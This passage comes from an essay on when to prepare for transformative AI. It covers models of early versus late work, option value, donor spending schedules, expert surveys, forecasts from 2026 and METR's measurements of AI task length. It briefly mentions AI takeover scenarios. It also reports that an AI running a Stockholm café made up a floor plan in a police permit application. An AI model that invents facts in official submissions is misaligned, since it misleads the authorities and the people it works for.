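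He also suspected that people would neglect to prepare for an early singularity because they hate looking silly. If the chance of one is 1%, 99 times out of 100 someone who spent 20 years preparing will seem to have wasted them. People looking back will also think the chance was closer to zero than it was.

Cotton-Barratt's "soon" period ends in 2035, and few forecasters would now call arrival before then a remote possibility. The blog Multiplier reports a recent forecast by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by March 2031. Cotton-Barratt allowed readers to move the cut-off. If we move it to March 2031, use Greenblatt's forecast and count everything afterwards as late, the first ratio rises from 0.22 to 1. With Cotton-Barratt's other medians unchanged, the first model gives 15 and the second gives 3, so both now favour work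 aimed at an early arrival.

The other medians have probably changed too. This hardly matters in the first model, because a late arrival allows more years of work, and the result would reverse only if those extra years left the total smaller. The second model is more sensitive, because when early and late arrival are equally likely, it favours whichever problem has had less work so far. If people have by now done twice as much work for an early arrival as for a late one, the ratio is 0.5 and the model favours late work again. The dispute then depends on what the field has been doing, and we can learn little about that from Cotton-Barratt's 2015 estimates.

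### Choices that people cannot reverse

Economists have a separate argument for waiting, which they developed for decisions about the environment. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that when people cannot undo a decision and expect to learn more, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. Economists call this option value, or quasi-option value. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

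Anthony Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains the reasoning using a piece of land and two periods. In a version with invented numbers, a dam in a valley will be worth 60 in the second period. The untouched valley will then be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances, and people will learn which at the start of that period.

If they must make a final decision today, they build the dam, because it is worth 60 and the valley is worth 50 on average. If they wait, they can keep the valley when it turns out to be worth 100 and build the dam when it doesn't, which is worth (100 + 60) / 2 = 80 on average. The option value is 80 - 60 = 20, so they should build today only if having the dam during the first period is worth more than 20.

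Spending on safety can be irreversible, like the dam, but so can the harm it would prevent. Robert Pindyck (2006) explains in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* that the first is a reason to wait for more information and the second is a reason to act. A power company that installs filters cannot get its money back if pollution proves harmless, but if the pollution does permanent damage, waiting destroys an option too. Which reason is stronger depends on how uncertain the costs and benefits are and how fast people will learn about them. Pindyck adds that damage may be slight up to some unknown threshold and catastrophic beyond it, which favours earlier action, though economists have no simple formula for how much earlier.

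With AI, the choice most like building the dam is creating a superintelligence that people can't switch off, so option value gives the strongest reason to delay that choice. It gives a weaker reason to delay safety measures, mainly those that are hard to undo. A law that confined powerful models to a few companies might be hard to repeal once those companies had grown rich from it. A research grant costs money that nobody can recover, but it doesn't prevent anyone from changing course the following year.

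The option to postpone also has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting, as Fisher notes. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the original result assumed information would arrive with time, whatever anyone decided about the land. Some knowledge about AI does arrive this way, since companies will keep building new systems whether or not safety researchers are at work. But learning how to detect a deceptive system requires experiments, and postponing them postpones the knowledge that was supposed to justify the delay.

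### How fast to spend money

Economists and philanthropists have studied the timing of spending in more detail than the timing of research, because money, unlike researchers' time, can be saved. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money donors have set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder divides its spending between research and influence over AI developers, and whatever it doesn't spend earns a return.

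The stock of research *R* changes each year by *x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*, where *x* is that year's spending on research. Because of the exponent, doubling a year's spending buys only 23% more new research. The second term means that existing research loses about 3% of its value every year as it goes out of date. Influence follows a similar equation with an exponent of 0.2, but half of it disappears in under three years, and competition makes it more expensive over time.

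Research and influence together determine how prepared people are. As preparedness increases, the chance that AGI goes well rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. A program searches for the schedule with the highest average chance of success across the dates when AGI might arrive. It also reduces the value of later success by 2% a year, to allow for other catastrophes that might come first.

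The small exponent is a strong reason not to save everything for the end. Ten times the money in a single year buys only about twice as much research (10^0.3). If we ignore interest and ageing, spreading a sum evenly over ten years buys about five times as much research as spending it all in one.

Cook and Corlouer found that funders should spend between 5% and 35% of their money each year until 2030. They estimated that funders were spending 3% or less. The right rate depended on the median date for AGI and on how hard it would be to make AGI safe.

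| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Safety is moderately hard | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

A funder facing a hard problem should spend faster if AGI is close, but save if it is distant. In the distant case, a small effort now would stay in the range where extra money achieves little, while a larger sum later might reach the range where it achieves much more.

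Even the best schedule was only 5% to 15% better than the simple rule of spending each year's returns and keeping the capital. Advance warning of AGI made a larger difference. If the funder learned for certain that AGI was a year away, and could spend 20% of its money in that year, the value of its plan rose by 56%. With six months' notice and the ability to spend 10%, it rose by 36%. The possibility of a warning also raised the recommended spending before any warning came, which Cook and Corlouer had not expected.

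In a later extension of the model, Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, calculated what a funder would gain by correcting a mistaken forecast. A funder who was almost sure of a medium wait, and switched to the best plan for a short one, gained 40%. A funder who switched from a short wait to a medium one gained 20%. With Cook's guesses for the other inputs, the loss from preparing too late is therefore about twice the loss from preparing too soon.

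Those guesses are the weakest part of the work. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook said he spent no more than five minutes thinking about some of them. It leaves out research funded by others, which the two men considered its greatest weakness, and it doesn't properly account for help from AI. In an earlier model, described in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the recommended spending never exceeded 5% a year, even if AGI was close. A reader of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* wondered whether something was wrong with the model, because its heaviest spending begins after the most likely date for AGI. That timing may be reasonable, since the most likely date can come early in a wide range, with most of the probability after it.

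Donors who wait also risk losing their money before they can spend it. The model assumes that unspent money grows steadily, but Cook's estimate of the money available to donors included $17 billion that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after the study appeared.

### Investing to give later

Some philanthropists would save much more than Cook and Corlouer recommend. Their view, known as patient philanthropy, is the formal version of Hanson's idea of saving now to pay for more work later. The economist Philip Trammell developed much of the theory. *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2024) studies donors who differ in patience and finds that in the simplest cases the more patient donors spend nothing early and the less patient spend nothing later. Impatient donors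 will pay for today's needs anyway, so a patient donor can do more by saving for later needs that impatient donors will leave unmet.

The charity Founders Pledge started such a fund with $1 million, as its *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* describes. Critics reply that giving now can earn a return too. In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) points out that poor people who receive cash today could invest it themselves and keep the gains.

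Neither side of that argument applies easily to AI risk. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* concedes that nobody has a simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. A fund meant to last a century is also a poor way to prevent something that may happen in ten years. The argument for faster spending in *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* depends mainly on this point, and would favor slower spending if AGI were unlikely to arrive this century.

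In the 2026 Forethought podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that saving makes sense even if AGI is close. They suggest that a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow 10- to 100-fold. They think money will still be useful when AGI arrives, and they would spend most of it during the intelligence explosion, when donors can buy research from AI systems.

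As a rough calculation, if savings grow tenfold but have an even chance of arriving too late, saving is worthwhile only if a later dollar does at least a fifth as much good as a dollar today. But with Cook and Corlouer's exponent, ten times the money buys only twice the research in a given year, so an even chance of being too late cancels the gain. MacAskill and Davidson's argument therefore works only if money goes much further when it pays for AI labour. It may, because a donor could copy a good AI researcher, and returns would then fall more slowly than they do with people, at least until computing power ran short.

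That August, Manifund, a group that funds charitable projects, published a reply titled *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. The reply argues that a donor who hands AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment has more or less let AI take over. It argues for spending while people still have some power, and says that giving now creates more opportunities to give within one to five years.

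Both sides support spending some money now, so they are closer than the titles suggest. According to *Contra MacAskill*, MacAskill still wants donors to fund the good opportunities available now, which he thinks could absorb perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The essay argues that donors could easily find more opportunities, since campaigns will spend about $20 billion on the 2026 American elections alone. A comment on the essay quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks anyone expecting an intelligence explosion soon should spend their charitable money as fast as possible.

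Money may also be plentiful if the savings do well. EA Funds, which makes grants to projects on AI and other risks, cites an estimate that fortunes made from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give away. If AI shares rise 100-fold, many other donors will be rich, and each extra dollar will matter less. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, this increases the total work that people will eventually do, which makes work now more valuable. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) concludes that money probably does more good before those donors arrive.

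Donors cannot buy everything they need at short notice. *We need unhobbled donors* points out that new researchers take time to become useful and that organisations need years to earn officials' trust. Donors who are saving to give just before the singularity should therefore still fund people and institutions early, or they may have nobody to give their money to. Michael Dickens (2026) takes a middle course with his own savings and wants to give the same amount every year until the singularity. His *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* models how large that amount should be when nobody knows the date.

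### Planning for the whole spread of dates

When Ord returned to the question in 2026, he focused less on the kind of work and more on the uncertainty about dates. He argued that experts disagree so widely that nobody should plan around a single year. His own forecast runs from about three years to a century. In his view, people should prepare for early, middle and late arrivals at the same time, in proportion to how likely each is and how much they can do about it.

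He warned officials against two mistakes. One is to use uncertainty as an excuse to believe whichever date is most convenient. If experts tell a mayor that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor can't carry on as usual just because it might not erupt. The other is to wait until the experts agree. They probably won't agree until the event is about to happen, and by then only the crudest measures will be available.

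Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to prepare for an early arrival more than its probability alone would suggest, because people are least ready for it. But he thinks the specialists who already work on AI risk may have focused on it too much. If transformative AI comes in 2035, nobody knows today who will be president. Different companies may be in the lead, the technology may be different, and China may make its own advanced chips. Plans that depend on today's politicians and firms will have lost much of their value, while efforts to build new fields and organisations and train students will have had time to produce results. Ord gives the example of Giving What We Can, a charity he founded with MacAskill in 2009 to encourage people to give away part of their income. More than 10,000 people have joined.

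Writing a book is another example. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would have if there were no chance of AI arriving first, so a five-year project beats a quick one if it would otherwise do more than 1.25 times as much good. Ord recognises that the true threshold is higher, because direct work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be the best about half the time after they allow for AI.

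Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) also defends planning for later dates. Leverage here means how much a person's effort would change the outcome if AI arrived at a given time. The paper compares full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045, and adds a point that earlier writers had neglected, that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future it saves is good. In its two sets of estimates, that future is 29% and 54% better if automation comes in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a slower transition would give a small group less chance to seize power. The estimates are lower for 2045 than for 2035, mainly because an authoritarian China would be more likely to lead.

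By those estimates, a person should focus on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk of takeover about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in that scenario. According to the note, experienced researchers who can start immediately plausibly meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027, so they should think more about 2035. People who want to improve how the future goes if AI doesn't take over should look at least ten years ahead. However, the underlying probabilities are two people's guesses, and they say they might easily have reached a different ranking on another day.

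Greenblatt agreed with much of what Ord said but replied that most people should still prepare for an early arrival. He argues that the danger is greater if AI comes soon, that fewer people will have worked on it, and that researchers can aim their work better because they know which companies, methods and politicians will probably be involved. He also expects work for an early arrival to remain fairly useful if AI comes late, and thinks work for a late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early. One risk of his advice is that a company can use the same reasoning to justify building dangerous AI quickly, by claiming that someone careful should get there first.

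Long research projects may still be useful if a singularity arrives early. As *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues, people can hand unfinished research to AI systems that can continue it. Even an incomplete programme would set out what those systems should work on, so people would depend less on AI's judgement about which questions matter.

Multiplier shows how strongly the answer can depend on leverage, using the example of someone choosing between a policy job now and a master's degree in 2027 and 2028. The degree would make her 40% more effective each year from 2029 to 2036 and would make no difference afterwards. If she plans around a single date, the end of 2033, the two options tie, because seven years of ordinary work achieve as much as five years at 1.4 times the effect.

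A better question for her is when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI. Greenblatt's rough weights put 15% of their importance before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036 and 40% after that. If she studies, she loses the 15 points before 2029 and gains 40% of the 45 points from 2029 to 2036, or 18 points, so she should take the degree. Multiplier then triples the value of work before 2029, because so few people would be working on the problem if AI came that soon. With that change, she loses 45 points by studying and still gains 18, so she should take the job.

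The factor of three is loosely based on a 2024 survey about a slightly different question, but any factor above 1.2 would give the same answer. The result depends more on what she would learn from the degree. If it doubled her effectiveness, she would gain 45 points and the two choices would be equal.

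## How near it is

People have been putting dates on the singularity for 60 years, and the earliest date has already passed. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would probably appear before the end of the twentieth century. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In 2005 Kurzweil predicted a machine with human-level intelligence in 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

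Good's prediction was wrong, and people who favour waiting often cite failures like it. But the period Vinge predicted has four years left, and Kurzweil's first date, which seemed implausibly early in 2005, is now later than some specialists expect.

### What past predictions are worth

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, and Kaj Sotala studied 257 predictions about AI, the oldest from the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each date to a single year and measured how far it was from the year of the prediction.

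Armstrong and Sotala found that more than a third of predictors put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing in. Experts and amateurs gave similar predictions, and predictions that had already failed were similar to those still open. The data did not support a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before they expect to die, in time to save them.

So we learn very little from a bare statement that AGI is 20 years away, even when an expert makes it. But the record of past predictions gives no reason to expect a late date either. Concluding from it that AGI must be a century away is just another prediction of the same kind. In 2012, a forecaster following the usual habit of predicting AGI in 15 to 25 years would have named a year between 2027 and 2037, and many of today's forecasters have reached that range by other methods.

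### Why surveys of researchers disagree

Surveys avoid the bias that comes from counting only people who chose to publish a prediction. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, including the 100 most-cited AI researchers. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues later surveyed much larger groups of people who had published at leading AI conferences.

| Survey | Answers | Milestone | Median year for a 50% chance |
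|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | AI can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | The same | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | (the same survey) | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |

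The median answer to the same question moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out between the two and evidently changed many respondents' minds.

The last two rows are harder to explain. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the answers are 69 years apart. Different people answered the two questions, and before answering the one about occupations, respondents had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Thinking about a real job probably reminds people of the parts that are hard to automate. Hanson took the gap as a sign that researchers are overconfident about anything abstract. It could equally mean that people find it hard to imagine an ordinary job disappearing.

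Researchers' forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Some were asked for the year in which the chance of AGI would reach 50%, and others for the chance of AGI within a fixed number of years. The second group's answers implied later dates. People with settled opinions would give the same forecast either way, so many researchers seem to have formed their opinions while answering the survey. Their answers are good evidence that informed people do not rule out AGI within a few decades, but poor evidence that it will arrive in any particular year.

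All these surveys are also old for this subject. The most recent was in 2023, before AI systems could reliably do an hour's worth of programming on their own.

### Forecasts in 2026

More recent forecasts come from small groups who follow AI closely and revise their dates often. They name different milestones, and a reader who compares only the years will see more disagreement than there is. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses three:

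- An *automated coder* is AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.
- A *top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks, which is close to what this subject usually calls AGI, or slightly beyond it.

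None of these is a singularity, although the second might start an intelligence explosion.

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier in every update this year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI had been improving at programming faster than they expected.

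In August the AI Futures Project added a method simple enough to check by hand. It starts from the uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it, and assumes that the gain (the uplift minus 1) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo guessed that the uplift was 2, that the gain doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months. That would put the automated coder in May 2028.

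The result doesn't depend much on the starting figure. METR had measured uplifts of only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study it thought was biased downwards. If the true uplift in August was 1.2, the gain has to grow 95-fold, which takes 33 months and moves the date by only a year. The assumption that the gain keeps doubling every 5 months matters more, and nobody has observed that trend for long.

Three months later the project changed its dates again in response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35% to 65% chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Both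 forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

They reached this view by several methods. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the methods start from Anthropic's own figures or METR's reading of them, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The project's model had also just done badly. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. A model that was so far off within three months could be wrong again, in either direction.

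Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but not its full size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%. He thought some people were treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it was only a possibility.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
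| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Wiblin, July 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Imaginable in 2027, plausible in 2028 |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | Full automation of AI research | 50% by March 2031 |
| Metaculus, January 2026 | A strong form of AGI | November 2033 |
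| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years |

Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive can change quickly. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes how the forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions and build up a record, was July 2031 at the start of 2025 and had moved two and a half years further away by the following January. People had hoped that training AI on mathematics and programming would also make it good at tasks like booking a flight or organising an event, but it mostly hadn't. By July, Wiblin's own dates had moved about a year closer. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and said that making them work would take a decade, but he changed his mind two months later.

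Some people expect a much longer wait. Wiblin says people in the AI industry disagree about whether superintelligence will arrive in 2028 or is 15 to 25 years away. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had both worked at the research group Epoch AI, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that AGI was about 30 years off. Ord's range leaves a 10% chance that transformative AI will take more than a century. Hanson's estimate of a hundred years, which he was still defending in 2024, is now at the far end of Ord's range.

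### What AI can do now

The forecasts rest largely on METR's measurements of the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the length at which the chance of success is 50%.

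*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the results up to February. The last row comes from METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
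| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Best public models | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |

The trend has also become steeper. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record and every 131 days since 2023. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

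The figures for early 2026 are very rough. Claude Opus 4.6 solved so many of METR's hardest tasks that its true time horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, which makes the November figure more reliable but not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

In January, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought this guess was much too cautious, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess. The change of tasks makes this a loose test, but it suggests that following a steady trend can give better predictions than reacting to one new model.

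The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure that combines about 40 benchmarks in different fields into one score. In August the AI Futures Project put the current score at 161 and its growth at about 15 points a year. According to Wiblin, the index has risen two to three times as fast since September 2024 as it did before. The index is useful for checking whether progress is slowing down, and so far it shows no slowdown. But no score on it corresponds to AGI, so it can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive.

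This year's results in mathematics are the clearest sign of how far AI has come. In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a set on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Wiblin explains that the model listed possible approaches and tried them one after another until one worked. The successful approach used a technique from a distant branch of mathematics that few specialists in the problem would have known.

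AI made a great deal of progress in mathematics in the five months after July, when Wiblin was still a little surprised that it hadn't done more. The Navier–Stokes result came in September. In November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The computer-checkable version of the proof was 17.4 million lines long at first. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. He adds that more proofs have followed quickly and that Google has begun to produce them too.

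These proofs show that AI can do more than repeat what people already know. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because a computer can check a proof, and AI improves fastest at work that gives such automatic feedback. Someone can accept all of these results and still doubt that AI can run a company or choose a good research question.

### Extending the trend

If a time horizon is now *h* hours and doubles every *d* months, it reaches *H* hours after *d* × log₂(*H* / *h*) months. A person works about 167 hours in a month and 2,000 in a year. A time horizon that starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months would therefore reach month-long tasks in about 9.5 months (September 2027) and year-long tasks in about 22 months (autumn 2028).

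The starting point is open to dispute. METR's human testers come to each task fresh, and Wiblin points out that an employee who knows the software well might need only a tenth of the time. A 50% success rate is also too low for most work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses figures he collected from inside AI companies to calculate that AI succeeds at real research tasks 80% of the time only when they would take a person about 9 minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

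The table applies the formula to these different starting points. The slower rate is METR's long-run estimate of 196 days, or about 6.4 months.

| Starting time horizon | Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 3.6 months | 9.5 months | 22 months |
| 27 hours | 6.4 months | 17 months | 40 months |
| 2.7 hours (staff who know the work) | 3.6 months | 21 months | 34 months |
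| 16 minutes (80% success on real tasks) | 3.6 months | 33 months | 46 months |
| 16 minutes (80% success on real tasks) | 6.4 months | 5 years | 7 years |

The starting values in the first and fourth rows differ by a factor of about 100, but their dates are only two years apart. Naam recognises that exponential growth quickly makes up for a low starting point, since about seven doublings close a hundredfold gap. His more serious objection is that the real figures are growing much more slowly than the benchmark. He finds that OpenAI's time horizon at 80% success rose far less from June to October than it would have on METR's trend.

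OpenAI's figures for longer tasks are less discouraging. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, the success rate was therefore 11 percentage points lower on tasks twice as long. If it drops by about the same amount with the next doubling, the October agents would succeed at 24% of tasks lasting 8 to 16 hours, roughly what the March agents managed on tasks a quarter as long. The length of task that agents complete at that rate would then have doubled twice in seven months, or once every 3.5 months, about the same pace as METR's trend.

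Both findings can be true. AI may be getting better at long tasks that it sometimes completes, while remaining unreliable on many short ones. Progress on long tasks helps a company that can check the results and throw away the failures, but a company that wants to leave the AI unsupervised needs it to become more reliable.

Forecasters don't expect every steep trend to continue. In July Wiblin calculated that Anthropic's revenue had been growing 85-fold a year, a rate that would make it as large as the world economy by early 2028. The AI Futures Project expected the growth to slow soon, and in August it assumed only five- to sevenfold a year.

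### Why the trend does not give a date

Even if the time horizon reaches a year in 2028, nobody knows what would follow. METR's tasks differ from most work in ways that its own researchers have listed, and Witkin quotes the list in *Against the METR graph*. A computer can score every task, so the tasks require little judgement. None involves working with or against anyone else, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake. Witkin adds that METR based its human completion times on a small, unrepresentative group of people. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace skilled workers.

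That goes too far, because AI has become much more useful to programmers over the same period. But AI does handle tidy work better than messy work. METR's November tests included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Performance is also uneven within AI research. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them.

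Running a business is messier still. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in the real world, put a model in charge of a café in Stockholm. Wiblin says the model hired two baristas, arranged the electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for permission to put tables outside. It also made up the floor plan for that application, sometimes failed to order food, and bought 120 eggs for a café that couldn't cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Many cafés run by people fail too, and the experiment had no human-run café for comparison, so it is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes AI makes than of how far AI is behind human managers.

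More controlled tests show a similar gap. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine, the best models were making about $10,000 by July, up from $1,000 a year earlier. The designers think a good human player could make more than $60,000. In AA-Briefcase, which imitates a month of office work using thousands of disorganised files, the best model met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time. Yet on short, well-defined professional tasks, AI graders preferred a person's answer over the same model's in less than 5% of comparisons.

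Newer models will have improved on these July figures. Wiblin says the important unknown is whether AI's performance on messy work is catching up with its performance on tidy work or falling further behind. Nobody can tell, because there is no common scale for comparing the two. If training on programming also improves judgement, AGI could arrive soon after AI can complete year-long software tasks. Otherwise, AI could be superhuman at programming for years before it can manage a shop.

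Reliability is a separate difficulty. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI's progress, objects that a graph of 50% success doesn't measure dependable performance. METR also publishes time horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter. According to METR's rule of thumb, which Wiblin reports, a model with an overall success rate of 50% always succeeds at a third of the tasks, sometimes succeeds at another third and never succeeds at the rest. More attempts will help only with the tasks it sometimes completes, and only if somebody can recognise a success. A company would still need people for the tasks it never completes.

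Physical limits could slow progress even after AI has mastered the mental work. AI researchers need computer chips to run experiments and train models, and automating the researchers doesn't produce more chips. Wiblin thinks that if a company replaced its whole staff with AI, its progress might only double, or might rise 10- or 20-fold. The world's stock of the machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year.

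So far AI companies have avoided this limit by buying chips that would otherwise have gone into phones, games and other computers. Wiblin expects that to become impossible by about 2032, when AI will use a very large share of all chips. A single model might then cost $1 trillion or even $10 trillion to train. If AI hasn't automated its own development by then, progress will probably slow to the pace at which people can build chip factories. This helps explain why a forecaster can put the median date in the 2030s and still give a serious chance to one many decades later.

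One argument for a long wait has also weakened recently. In January Wiblin thought AI was improving largely because companies let it think for longer, and that this would soon make it as expensive as the people it replaced. Redwood Research then found in METR's data that AI's cost had stayed at about 3% of a person's, even as the tasks became longer. By July Wiblin had largely withdrawn the argument.

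The trend could also put the date too late. An intelligence explosion might not need an AI that can do a year's work as well as the best researcher. Wiblin notes that AI systems that are only adequate at parts of the job might compensate by being very numerous and very fast. In that case the dangerous moment could come well before the time horizon reaches 2,000 hours, and before any AI can run a café at a profit.

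### When a distant date is still near

In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, described how these forecasts had shortened. Ten years earlier, people who thought human-level AI might arrive in 10 or 20 years had short timelines, and sceptics thought it was many decades away or might never come. By 2025, the sceptics were the people who said 10 or 20 years. Toner argued that people can still make the case that human-level AI is extremely unlikely within 20 years, but that this is now a minority view they have to defend.

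Her point matters because whether a danger is near enough to act on depends on how long it takes to prepare, and 10 or 20 years may not be enough. Suppose a new kind of international inspection needs 12 years of research, negotiation and training. If governments start today, they will finish at the end of 2038, Ord's median year, with about an even chance of being too late. If they first wait five years for experts to agree, they will finish in 2043. On the AI Futures Project's dates, even a two-year programme started today would probably finish after a superhuman AI researcher arrives.

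Even Ord's forecast, which is much more cautious than the project's, gives a 1 in 10 chance of transformative AI within three years. That is enough to reject the claim that the singularity is too distant to work on. Defending the claim would require confidence that the wait will be much longer than any plausible lead time. Slow progress on messy work is a good reason to think the wait could be that long, but nobody can measure that progress well enough to be confident. Wiblin says that even if AGI takes until 2036, which would now count as a long wait, society will have very little time to prepare for so large a shock.

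## How much warning there would be

People who plan to wait need an early sign that most decision-makers believe. Yudkowsky predicted in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) that nothing short of a working AGI would be such a sign.

### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded to the smoke. When two actors sat with the student and ignored it, only 10% did. Nobody wanted to look frightened over nothing, and each person took the others' calm as a sign that all was well. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

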